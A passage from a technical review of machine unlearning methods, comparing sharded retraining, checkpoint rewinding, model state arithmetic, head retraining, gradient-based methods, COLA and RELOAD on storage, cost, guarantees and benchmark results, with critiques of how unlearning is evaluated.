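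SISA-FC used the least storage and retrained fastest, but its accuracy was 20–30% lower than SISA-A's on all three text tasks. SISA-A came close to a model trained without shards, scoring 92% against 93% on film reviews and 70% against 75% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining took about 145 seconds for SISA-A and 1,580 to 1,868 seconds for the unsharded model. SISA-A was therefore 11 to 13 times as fast, although the paper describes a hundredfold improvement.

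Sharding seems more useful for adapters than for heads. A head on a frozen backbone can train on stored features, often within minutes, so splitting its data into shards lowers accuracy to speed up training that is already fast. Adapters change the features in every block, so the developer has to run the whole network at every training step.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, combine layers and slices more closely. Their method, S³T, adds a small trainable matrix to the frozen weights of each layer and trains these additions from the top of the network down:

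1. Train the top layer's addition on slice 1, with all the others switched off.
2. Freeze it, and train the addition one layer below on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue down the network, with one more slice for each layer.

If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the developer using S³T switches off the third addition and every one below it. This returns the model to exactly its state after the second stage, with no retraining, so one set of weights replaces all the slice checkpoints. S³T keeps the top additions, which have seen the least data, and switches off the lower ones, whereas head retraining keeps the lower layers and replaces the top ones.

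A deletion from slice 1 switches off every addition, so the developer also trains copies on the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has the additions trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, the third copy is the best one left because it keeps the additions trained on slices 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that using more orders than slices does not increase the number of deletions the system can handle before it needs full retraining.

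The analysis of S³T treats deletions as random draws that continue until no shard has a usable model. With five shards of four slices and no retraining, SISA lasts until deletions have affected the first slice of every shard, about 46 deletions on average. S³T with four slice orders lasts until deletions have affected all 20 slices, about 72 on average. In an experiment with these settings, SISA ran out of models after about 40 deletions. Over 1,000 deletions on CIFAR-10, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletion as S³T, and full retraining after each request took 25 times as long as S³T.

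S³T requires extra training before release to produce all the copies, and the model gets worse as its additions are switched off. Switching them off also discards what they learned from people whose data was not deleted. A system trained without the deleted example would have every addition working, so S³T does not strictly meet Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning. It does meet Goel and colleagues' looser definition, since no working part was trained on the deleted data. Like head retraining on a pretrained backbone, it cannot unlearn anything from the pretraining data.

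### Rewinding to a checkpoint that saw the forget set

*Rewind-to-Delete* works on one ordinary network, without shards. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. To delete data, the developer loads that checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set alone, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. The method is not exact because the checkpoint was trained on data that included the forget set, so the noise has to hide the remaining difference from full retraining.

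If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can compute one by running the training steps backwards. Each backward step solves an equation for the previous weights, and the solution is unique if the step size is small enough. The computation requires the full training data, including the forget set, so the developer has to do it before erasing that set.

The proof, which covers nonconvex losses, assumes that no example's gradient is ever longer than a constant G, and that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. For ε up to 1, the unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if the noise has standard deviation

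σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

where m of the n examples are deleted. When m is a small part of n and the step size is η,

h(K) ≈ (1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K

At K = T this is zero, and the method becomes full retraining with no noise. When K < T, it depends heavily on the exponents. Two training runs on slightly different data can drift apart exponentially on a nonconvex loss, and the checkpoint contains most of that drift unless it comes from very early in training.

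*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extends the proof to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch at each step and is the method behind nearly all deep learning. It also covers easier losses. On a convex loss the two runs drift apart at a steady rate, while on a strongly convex loss, whose curvature is at least some positive μ everywhere, training pulls them back together. The table shows the noise required as a share of the noise required with no rewinding. It uses the paper's formulas for training that keeps the weights within a bounded region, with T = 1,000, ηL = 0.01 for the nonconvex loss and ημ = 0.01 for the strongly convex one.

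| Steps rerun, out of 1,000 | Strongly convex | Convex | Nonconvex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.5% | 50% | 99% |
| 900 | 0.4% | 10% | 63% |
| 990 | 0.03% | 1% | 9% |

For a deep network with these constants, rerunning half the training hardly reduces the noise. The reduction is larger with a smaller step size or a shorter run. With ηL = 0.001, for example, rerunning half the training cuts the noise by 38%.

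Random batches require even more noise. Mu and Klabjan bound only the average distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, and turning that bound into a guarantee means dividing it by δ. At δ = 0.00001, the required noise is 100,000 times what it would be if a bound of the same size always held. Rewinding with stochastic gradients can therefore be certified in principle, but the required noise would ruin most deep networks.

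### Descending from the final weights

Mu and Klabjan compare rewinding with an earlier algorithm, Descent-to-Delete, which starts from the final weights, continues training on the retain set and then adds noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Their proof for Descent-to-Delete covers only strongly convex losses and forget sets below a certain share of the data. On those losses, Descent-to-Delete has tighter bounds than rewinding, with a division by √δ instead of δ. Some noise is needed however long the descent lasts, and if the initial weights were good, the descent may take longer than retraining.

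A one-layer head with weight decay on frozen features has a strongly convex loss. Descent-to-Delete therefore provides a certified version of head fine-tuning, as long as the frozen layers were never trained on the forget set.

In experiments on two deep networks, descending behaved less predictably than rewinding. On hospital records, rewinding moved the weights towards those of the retrained model, while descending moved them away from those of both the original and retrained models and improved performance even on the forget set. On photographs of celebrities, descending barely changed the model, while rewinding moved it away from the original but no closer to the retrained one.

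*Rewind-to-Delete* used the same two tasks, predicting whether a hospital stay would exceed a week and classifying the celebrities' gender. It deleted all the data of 1–2% of the people, which is closer to a real request than deleting a class. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Celebrity photographs | Forget set | Test images |
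|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Rewound by 7–10% of training | 0.924 | 0.948 |
| Rewound by 36–37% | 0.927 | 0.953 |
| Rewound by 74% | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Retrained, no noise | 0.946 | 0.984 |

The paper counts a larger drop on the forget set as better unlearning. But all three rewound models scored lower on that set than the retrained model, and they also lost about three points on test images, so much of the drop probably came from the noise. On the hospital records, every model scored within 0.002 of the original on the forget set, a difference too small to tell them apart.

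The theorem's guarantee also does not cover these results. The authors chose the noise level of 0.01 to allow comparison with other methods instead of calculating it from the formula, and they trained with large batches, although the theorem requires the full dataset at every step. In other tests they set the noise by formula, but they estimated L and G by sampling, which can miss the largest values.

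### Past states of a language model

Rerunning even a tenth of a large language model's pretraining may be too expensive. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint to estimate what the forget set did to the weights, and subtract the estimate from the final model. They call this model state arithmetic (MSA):

1. Load a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, with weights θ₀.
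2. Fine-tune it on the forget set, which gives θ₁.
3. Fine-tune θ₀ separately on an equally large sample of the retain set, which gives θ₂.
4. Starting from the final weights θ, compute θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀), where α and β are tuned on validation data.

The compute the method needs depends on the size of the forget set, not the retain set. The method has no guarantee, because the forget set's effect on an early checkpoint may differ from its effect during the original training.

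Rezaei and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of those authors, 20 in this test. They used OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens before it learned about the authors. GPT-4o judged which of several candidate answers each response most resembled. The first column gives the share of responses about forgotten authors that did not match the true answer, and the second gives the share of those responses that matched the retrained model's answer. The third gives the share of acceptable answers about the other authors.

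| Model | Fact forgotten | Matches retrained model | Other authors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the authors | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3.7 trillion tokens | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

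NPO and RMU change the final model without using a saved checkpoint. RMU removes more facts and preserves more of the rest, but the resulting model often declines to answer questions about the forgotten authors, which could reveal who they are. MSA's answers match the retrained model's most often, but still less than half the time.

The checkpoint does not need to be recent, since one from about 300 billion tokens earlier worked as well as the last one. But a clean checkpoint helps. In a test on a smaller model that learned about the authors and then trained on other text, a checkpoint saved before it learned about them gave a match of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for one saved afterward.

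A simpler method than MSA is easy to apply to TOFU. The developer has the checkpoint saved just before training on TOFU's fictional authors and could fine-tune it on only the 180 who are not in the forget set, which is how Rezaei and colleagues made their retrained model. MSA is more useful when a lot of other training followed the forget set, as in pretraining.

### Subtracting stored updates

Amnesiac unlearning stores the change each batch makes to the weights, rather than whole checkpoints, and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained deleted examples. The result is approximate because every later update depended on the changes being subtracted. The subtraction also removes the contributions of retained examples in those batches.

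Storing every update takes a lot of space. An 18-layer network has about 11 million weights, which take up 45 megabytes. Eight passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, as in Gogineni and Nadimi's experiments, produce 3,128 updates, which take up about 140 gigabytes.

Removing a class severely damaged the model, as in Goel and colleagues' test. Gogineni and Nadimi's network had only 13.6% accuracy on the other nine classes afterward. Their own version of the method stores only a random part of each update, discarding up to about 90% in the first layers and 40–50% in the last. This reduced storage by 75% on average and kept accuracy at 73.7%, about the same as full retraining.

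That version makes the same assumption about early layers as head retraining and is open to the same objection. The model's zero accuracy on that class is weak evidence of forgetting, because Gogineni and Nadimi discarded as much of the updates as they could while keeping that accuracy at zero.

### How head retraining compares

| Method | Extra storage | Planning before training | Cost as deletions grow | Guarantee |
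|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head retraining | None | None | Constant | None if the frozen layers saw the forget set |
| SISA | One checkpoint per slice of each shard | Shards and slices | Rises to that of full retraining | Exact |
| S³T | Several sets of additions per shard | Shards, slices and orders | Little at first, then full retraining | Exact in the looser sense, for fine-tuning data |
| *Rewind-to-Delete* | One checkpoint | None, if the developer can compute the checkpoint | Constant, but with more noise | Certified, under strong assumptions |
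| MSA | One early checkpoint | Saving the checkpoint | Rises with the forget set | None |
| Amnesiac unlearning | One update per training step | Recording every batch | Rises with the batches affected | None |

SISA is clearly the better choice for guaranteed unlearning if the developer can plan ahead, expects few deletions and has enough data for each shard. Head retraining is easier to apply to an existing model and reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, but it lacks SISA's guarantee.

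The papers on SISA, S³T, *Rewind-to-Delete* and MSA include no experiments comparing their methods with head retraining of an ordinary network, although *Rewind-to-Delete* lists it among earlier approaches. Goel and colleagues made the only direct comparison, finding amnesiac unlearning far less accurate than EU-k after class removal.

A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation. By the earlier count, a step of head retraining with random crops takes 1.2F and a step of full training takes 3F, so 30 passes of head retraining require as much computation as 12 passes of full training. With that budget, the developer could either reset the head and retrain it for 30 passes, or restore every layer to its state after 18 of 30 passes and train the whole network for the remaining 12.

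Maini and colleagues' experiments suggest that restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove wrong labels better than retraining only the last layer. Their network had learned few of those labels partway through training, so restoring every layer to that point would remove most of them, whereas retraining only the last layer left nearly all in place. The restored network would be unlikely to relearn them from further training on clean data. The influence of a correctly labelled photograph is harder to remove this way, because it affects the weights from early in training and is already present in a checkpoint from the middle.

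## Comparison with gradient-based methods

Most unlearning methods start from the original model's final weights and take gradient steps that can change every layer, so they don't need saved checkpoints or frozen layers. They can alter the early features that head retraining leaves in place, but they aren't guaranteed to. The certified version of fine-tuning covers only strongly convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

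### What each method minimises

Let L_r(θ) be the average loss on the retain set for a model with weights θ, and L_f(θ) the average loss on the forget set.

Fine-tuning minimises L_r(θ) and never uses the forget set. It is head fine-tuning with k covering every layer, and it has the same weakness that the weights may hardly change if the original model already fits the retain set.

Sparsity-promoting fine-tuning, or ℓ1-sparse, adds a penalty on the size of the weights and minimises

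L_r(θ) + γ Σ |θⱼ|

In the earlier two-weight example, fine-tuning left the second weight at 3 because the retained example gave it no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the penalty moves that weight towards zero by 0.001 per step, so it reaches zero after 3,000 steps. The retained example keeps the first weight close to 2. A penalty that is too large also removes weights needed to fit the retained data, which lowers accuracy.

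Gradient ascent minimises −L_f(θ) and needs only the forget set. Its weakness is that the usual loss, −ln p, has no upper limit as p, the probability of the correct label, falls. The loss is 0.7 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 13.8 at p = 0.000001, so ascent continues long after the model has forgotten the example and damages everything else. NegGrad+ adds the retain set to limit the damage and minimises

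β L_r(θ) − (1 − β) L_f(θ)

This still has no lower limit, so the result depends on β and on when the developer stops.

SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher. Let D(x) be the KL divergence between the original model's predicted probabilities for x and the current model's. SCRUB minimises

L_r(θ) + α · (average D on the retain set) − (average D on the forget set)

by alternating steps on the two sets. The last term is also unlimited. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, which introduced SCRUB, therefore has a variant for privacy that returns to an earlier point in the unlearning run, where the error on the forget set is close to the error expected on unseen examples.

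Random labelling and SalUn both minimise the loss on the deleted examples with wrong labels, but SalUn updates only weights for which |∂L_f/∂θⱼ| exceeds a threshold, often the median. The minimum of this loss differs from the result of full retraining. If the label of a deleted cat picture is drawn at random from nine other classes, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/9 and "cat" a probability of zero. A model that had never seen the picture would rarely spread its probabilities so evenly, so the deleted pictures can stand out.

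### Twelve methods compared

Jeon and colleagues compared these methods with EU-k and CF-k after deleting one class of CIFAR-10 from an 18-layer network. The membership column gives the share of deleted images that an attack classified as training data. IDI is the information difference index, on which the original model scores 1 and the retrained model scores 0. Their tables list NegGrad+ as gradient ascent.

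| CIFAR-10 | Forget set needed | Test accuracy | Membership | IDI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | No | 95.6% | 10.6% | 0 | 154.6 |
| EU-5 | No | 95.3% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| CF-5 | No | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| EU-10 | No | 93.6% | 15.2% | −0.35 | 2.4 |
| CF-10 | No | 95.0% | 11.6% | −0.06 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning | No | 95.1% | 0.2% | 0.67 | 6.4 |
| ℓ1-sparse | No | 94.9% | 1.6% | 0.29 | 3.0 |
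| NegGrad+ | Yes | 93.1% | 25.4% | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| SCRUB | Yes | 95.4% | 19.7% | −0.06 | 3.5 |
| Random labelling | Yes | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| SalUn | Yes | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.94 | 3.5 |
| Bad Teacher | Yes | 95.0% | 68.2% | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| COLA | No | 95.4% | 12.6% | 0.01 | 4.9 |

All twelve methods made the model misclassify at least 98% of the deleted images and kept accuracy on the retain set above 99%, so they look equally good on those two measures. SalUn and random labelling can update early layers but left nearly all the class information in the features, so a method evidently doesn't always remove information from the layers it can change.

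COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method. It first trains every layer before the output layer with a contrastive loss on the retain set. For an image i with features zᵢ, the loss is the average, over the other images p of the same class in the batch, of

−ln [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

where a runs over all the other images in the batch and τ is a constant. Minimising it draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The deleted class has no images in the batch, so nothing holds its cluster together, and its features fall into the clusters of other classes. COLA then resets the output layer, as EU-1 does, but trains the whole network afterwards. Its low IDI is less surprising than it looks, because the same team designed COLA to correct what the index measures.

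The second test deleted five classes of ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, from a 50-layer network.

| ImageNet-1K | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership | IDI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 88.8% | 75.9% | 9.4% | 0 | 2,662 |
| EU-5 | 79.6% | 71.2% | 13.3% | 0.18 | 193 |
| CF-5 | 84.3% | 74.2% | 10.2% | 0.70 | 82 |
| EU-10 | 71.8% | 65.8% | 16.7% | −0.05 | 194 |
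| CF-10 | 80.9% | 72.3% | 14.0% | 0.61 | 82 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.5% | 76.2% | 8.2% | 0.10 | 140 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 85.3% | 74.8% | 8.8% | 0.24 | 227 |
| NegGrad+ | 80.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% | 0.33 | 212 |
| SCRUB | 88.4% | 76.5% | 7.4% | 0.52 | 426 |
| Random labelling | 86.5% | 75.2% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 201 |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 75.5% | 0.5% | 0.34 | 794 |
| Bad Teacher | 84.0% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 1.15 | 212 |
| COLA | 87.9% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 0.04 | 171 |

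After unlearning with SalUn, the model still recognised about a tenth of the deleted images, compared with at most 2.5% after any other method. Plain fine-tuning did better here than on CIFAR-10. Without using the forget set, it kept full accuracy, reduced the IDI to 0.10 and ran faster than EU-5 and EU-10.

### Depth, cost and accuracy

On CIFAR-10, EU-10 took less than a minute longer than EU-5 and lowered the IDI from 0.53 to below zero, but its test accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Jeon and colleagues ran the same comparison on other networks, including vision transformers (ViT) pretrained on a larger image collection.

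| Dataset and network | IDI, EU-5 | IDI, EU-10 | Test accuracy, EU-5 | Test accuracy, EU-10 | Test accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.53 | −0.35 | 95.3% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 1.05 | 0.76 | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.90 | 0.27 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 0.06 | −0.22 | 75.0% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 0.52 | 0.05 | 78.3% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
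| CIFAR-100, ViT | 1.14 | 0.85 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 0.18 | −0.05 | 71.2% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.52 | −2.66 | 80.0% | 76.3% | 80.4% |

Head retraining lowered test accuracy by at least two points whenever it brought the IDI below 0.2, and by about one point at most when the IDI stayed above 0.2.

The two results may have the same cause. Layers trained only briefly after a reset separate every class less well, including the deleted one. A network with random weights has an IDI of −1.28 on CIFAR-10, so an IDI near or below zero can reflect damaged features as well as successful forgetting. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues warn against using the IDI alone, citing the accuracy of EU-10 and CF-10 on ImageNet.

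Their measurements also partly support freezing the early layers. In class removal, the original and retrained models had almost the same amount of information about the deleted class in their early layers and differed mainly in the last few. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the early features of both models nearly determine whether a picture belongs to the deleted class, so the measure could show only a small difference there.

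### Lost accuracy and training budgets

EU-10 scored ten points below the retrained model on ImageNet. The original model has the same layers that EU-10 freezes and scores 76.1%, about as high as the retrained model, so those layers can support a much better head than the one EU-10 learned.

The more likely cause is short training. The retrained model trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, while EU-10 trained for only five, at a much lower learning rate. EU-10 also classified only 71.8% of its training images correctly, compared with 88.8% for the retrained model, which suggests that its head had not finished training. Goel and colleagues retrained the head for as many epochs as in full training, and their model with ten retrained layers lost only 0.4 points.

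Training the final layers for longer would eliminate the time saved. Each EU-10 pass on ImageNet took about 39 minutes, while each pass of full retraining took about 30, perhaps because the unlearning runs used smaller batches. At that pace, 90 passes of head retraining would take 58 hours and full retraining 44. On CIFAR-10, EU-5 was 100 times as fast as full retraining, but making 14 passes instead of 300 accounted for a factor of 21. A fairer baseline would be a new network trained from scratch on the retain set for the same amount of time. Its accuracy might be poor, but it would contain nothing from the forget set.

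CF-10 started from a trained head and still lost almost four points of accuracy on ImageNet in two passes. Training usually ends at a very low learning rate, and raising it can undo part of the final improvement. Full fine-tuning used a gentler learning-rate setting and lost no accuracy. CF-10's low accuracy is therefore also weak evidence against freezing layers.

### Random removal

Jeon and colleagues also deleted 500 random images from each CIFAR-10 class, using the same 18-layer network. For these deletions they used COLA+, a version of COLA that relabels each deleted image with the model's second most probable class and therefore needs the forget set.

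| Model | Error on deleted images | Error on test images | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 3.9% | 4.7% | 75.1% |
| EU-10 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 83.4% |
| CF-10 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.0% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 5.5% | 8.7% | 77.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.9% | 8.1% | 85.5% |
| SCRUB | 4.3% | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| Random labelling | 4.8% | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| SalUn | 2.7% | 8.3% | 83.5% |
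| Bad Teacher | 5.5% | 8.5% | 39.5% |
| COLA+ | 3.9% | 6.8% | 83.5% |

COLA+ almost exactly matches the retrained model's error on deleted images, which papers often use to score unlearning, and SCRUB comes close. But both models have higher error than the retrained model on new images, so their error on deleted images should be higher too if those images no longer influenced them. COLA+ gets 6.8% of new images wrong but only 3.9% of deleted ones, which suggests it still retains information about many of them. The gap is larger for EU-10, at 3.8 points, and is 0.8 points for the retrained model.

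Random labelling has the smallest gap of any unlearning method, 1.7 points, but it forgets too much when measured by a membership attack based on prediction uncertainty. The attack is inaccurate, classifying 75% of the deleted images as training data even on the model that never saw them. After random labelling, it classifies only 22.5% of them as training data. The model's predictions on the relabelled images have become unusually uncertain, and someone could use this uncertainty to identify which images were deleted.

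Full fine-tuning isn't always better than head retraining for unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the gap between deleted and new images was 11.6 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after EU-10. The fully retrained model made slightly more errors on the deleted images than on the new ones.

### Choosing weights by sensitivity

Depth is a crude way to choose which weights to change. In *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation*, the number of weights that EU-5 retrains across four networks ranges from 6,666 in VGG to 2.37 million in an 18-layer residual network. One convolutional layer near the end of either network has about 2.36 million weights, so the paper must have counted steps such as normalisation and activation as layers, and its EU-5 must have retrained at most one convolutional layer. This probably explains part of the weak forgetting that the paper reports for EU-5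 and EU-10.

The paper's own Top-K method computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each weight, slightly changes the 30 to 50 weights with the largest gradients, and then trains on the retain set. The training loss includes a term that keeps the model's predictions for the deleted data close to the original model's. The paper uses the original model as a stand-in for the retrained one, which may be reasonable for a small random deletion, but the term also rewards the model for retaining what it learned from the deleted data.

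### RELOAD

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method called RELOAD, which selects weights by their gradients but doesn't need the deleted records. When training ends, the developer saves the gradient of the total loss on all the data, g. After a deletion request, the developer computes the gradient on the retain set, g_r. Gradients add up over examples, so the difference g − g_r is the gradient on the forget set. RELOAD then goes as follows:

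1. Take one step of gradient ascent, which adds η(g − g_r) to the weights.
2. Give each weight a "knowledge value", (|g − g_r| + ε) / (|g| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. Reset the weights with the lowest values, wherever they are in the network.
4. Train the whole network on the retain set until it converges.

A weight with g = 0.1 and g_r = 0.4 has a knowledge value of about 3. Another with g = 0.1 and g_r = 0.09 has a value of about 0.1 and is more likely to be reset. The reasoning is that a weight with a small gradient on the forget set already fits that data well. SalUn uses nearly the opposite rule, updating the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn's selection did no better than a random one, so RELOAD's performance may come more from resetting and retraining than from its selection rule.

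On random deletions from CIFAR-100, RELOAD came much closer to full retraining than the other methods did. After 10% of the dataset was deleted from an 18-layer network, the retrained model classified 74.9% of the deleted images correctly. RELOAD came within 0.3 points of that, SalUn within 13.1, full fine-tuning within 16.5, EU-k within 17.9 and SCRUB within 18.9. RELOAD took 12% of the time of full retraining, compared with 21% for EU-k. On CIFAR-10, RELOAD had no advantage over fine-tuning. It was 1.8 points from the retrained model, compared with 1.5 for fine-tuning and 3.8 for EU-k. For 30% deletions, the paper lists the same retrained accuracy of 94.4% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes those results less reliable.

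The saved gradient is also a privacy risk, because a company that deletes a person's record but keeps the gradient can still recover part of it. Anyone who has the saved gradient and the retain set can do the same subtraction as RELOAD, and if only one record was deleted, the result is that record's gradient. In the final layer, dividing the gradient of a class's weights by the gradient of its bias then gives the record's features. The paper argues that it is hard to reconstruct records from a gradient summed over the whole dataset, but that argument doesn't cover someone who also has the retain set.

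For language models, RELOAD works on a few chosen layers and replaces the saved gradient with prompts about the subject to be forgotten. It takes a gradient ascent step on the model's answers to these prompts, resets the selected weights, and repairs the model using a small sample of retained text. The paper reports tests on Llama-2-7B with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Forget quality is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. Utility measures performance on everything else.

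| Authors deleted | Forget quality, RELOAD | Change in utility, RELOAD | Change in utility, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | −0.29 | −0.63 |
| 20 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.63 |

RELOAD took less than eight minutes on one graphics card to delete two authors, and it changed less than 7% of the weights. When it deleted ten or more, the model lost about half of its utility, assuming that gradient ascent's loss of 0.63 represents all of it. The paper suggests that the repair sample, at most 195 items, may have been too small. It also says that the method used less than 0.025% of the retained data, which looks like an error. TOFU has 4,000 questions, 20 per author, so deleting two authors leaves 3,960, and 0.025% of those is about one question.

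### Editing only the output layer

Kim, Lee and Woo, in *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2024), go to the other extreme and change only the classification layer. Their method deletes a class using the forget set alone. For each deleted image, it nudges the frozen features in the direction that most increases the head's error, until they resemble those of a neighbouring class. It then trains the head to give the original features that class's label, minimising

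(1 − α) · (loss on the new label) + α · T² · (KL divergence from the softened target)

The second term trains the head to match the full set of probabilities for the nudged features, and T controls how much they are smoothed. Once the head stops assigning an image to the deleted class, its own prediction becomes the target, so the method has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the method took 4.4 seconds, compared with 546 seconds for fine-tuning and 2,871 for retraining. The resulting model had 0% accuracy on the deleted class and 93.5% on the other nine, one percentage point above the retrained model. Using only 500 of the 5,000 deleted images, the method took 1.5 seconds and worked about as well.

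Kim and colleagues describe this as completely forgetting the class, but their tests measure only accuracy and time. The method quickly stops the model from predicting the class but removes nothing from the layers below. The features are identical to the original model's, so the IDI would be 1, as it is for Jeon and colleagues' six-second head distillation.

### Why the rankings keep changing

SCRUB has an IDI of −0.06 on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, 0.91 with a vision transformer, and −0.85 on ImageNet with another transformer. Some of this variation comes from the networks and some from how researchers run the comparisons.

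Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, studied the random seed used to train the original model. Researchers commonly train one model and run each unlearning method on it several times. This captures the randomness of the unlearning but not that of the original training. If Z is a method's score and S the training seed, the full variance is

Var(Z) = Var(E[Z | S]) + E[Var(Z | S)]

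and a test on a single model estimates only the second term, for one value of S. Suppose a method with no randomness of its own leaves 0% of a class recognised in one trained model, 40% in another and 5% in a third. Repeating it on the first model gives 0% every time, with an apparent error of zero.

Lanyon and colleagues compared eleven unlearning runs on one trained model with single runs on eleven models, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 and a 20-class version of the dataset. SSD and a related method, LFSSD, are deterministic, so researchers usually run them only once, but their results varied greatly with the training seed. *Deep Unlearn* had already reached the same general conclusion. Lanyon and colleagues report no tests of EU-k, SCRUB or SalUn, so how much the training seed affects those methods remains open.

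Jeon and colleagues ran each method five times, but their main tables give only single figures for the accuracy of the original and retrained models. If all five runs started from the same original model, the small error ranges don't include variation from the training seed. They also chose learning rates and numbers of passes based on accuracy on deleted and test images, so a method tuned to reduce the IDI might rank quite differently.

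The choice of reference model also affects which method does best, meaning which has the IDI closest to zero. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, COLA (−0.04) and EU-5 (0.06) come closest when the reference is the retrained model. When Jeon and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as the reference instead, those scores became −0.38 and −0.25, and CF-10 came closest at −0.10. They note that the order from lowest to highest IDI stays the same, even though the best method changes.

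### Which method suits which deletion

If a model was pretrained on other data and only its fine-tuning data are in question, developers should start by timing an exact rerun of the fine-tuning. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the rerun took 91 minutes, less than fine-tuning the original model on the retain set (130 minutes) or running COLA (116 minutes). EU-5 took only 30 minutes but left an IDI of 0.90.

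To unlearn a whole class from a model that outsiders can only query, editing or retraining the output layer is usually enough, and layer attack unlearning is the fastest option if the developer still has the forget set. If the weights will be public, the features have to change too. COLA has the most consistent results for this and needs only the retain set, though most of the evidence comes from its designers. Full fine-tuning is simpler and worked well on the 50-layer ImageNet network, but it worked badly on the ImageNet transformer, where its IDI was 0.94.

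For scattered individual records, head retraining and the standard gradient methods all leave detectable differences from a retrained model. RELOAD has the best published results on CIFAR-100, but another team needs to replicate them. To use it, the developer must have saved the gradient or still have the forget set. RELOAD also looks promising when the developer has found only some of the poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it corrected the model's answers even when only 10% of those images had been identified.

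A developer who no longer has the retain set can't use head retraining, fine-tuning or COLA. Gradient ascent is still possible, and is safest with few steps and a small forget set. When a language model's pretraining data is inaccessible, RELOAD's version needs only prompts and a small repair sample, but its results support using it for only a couple of subjects at a time.
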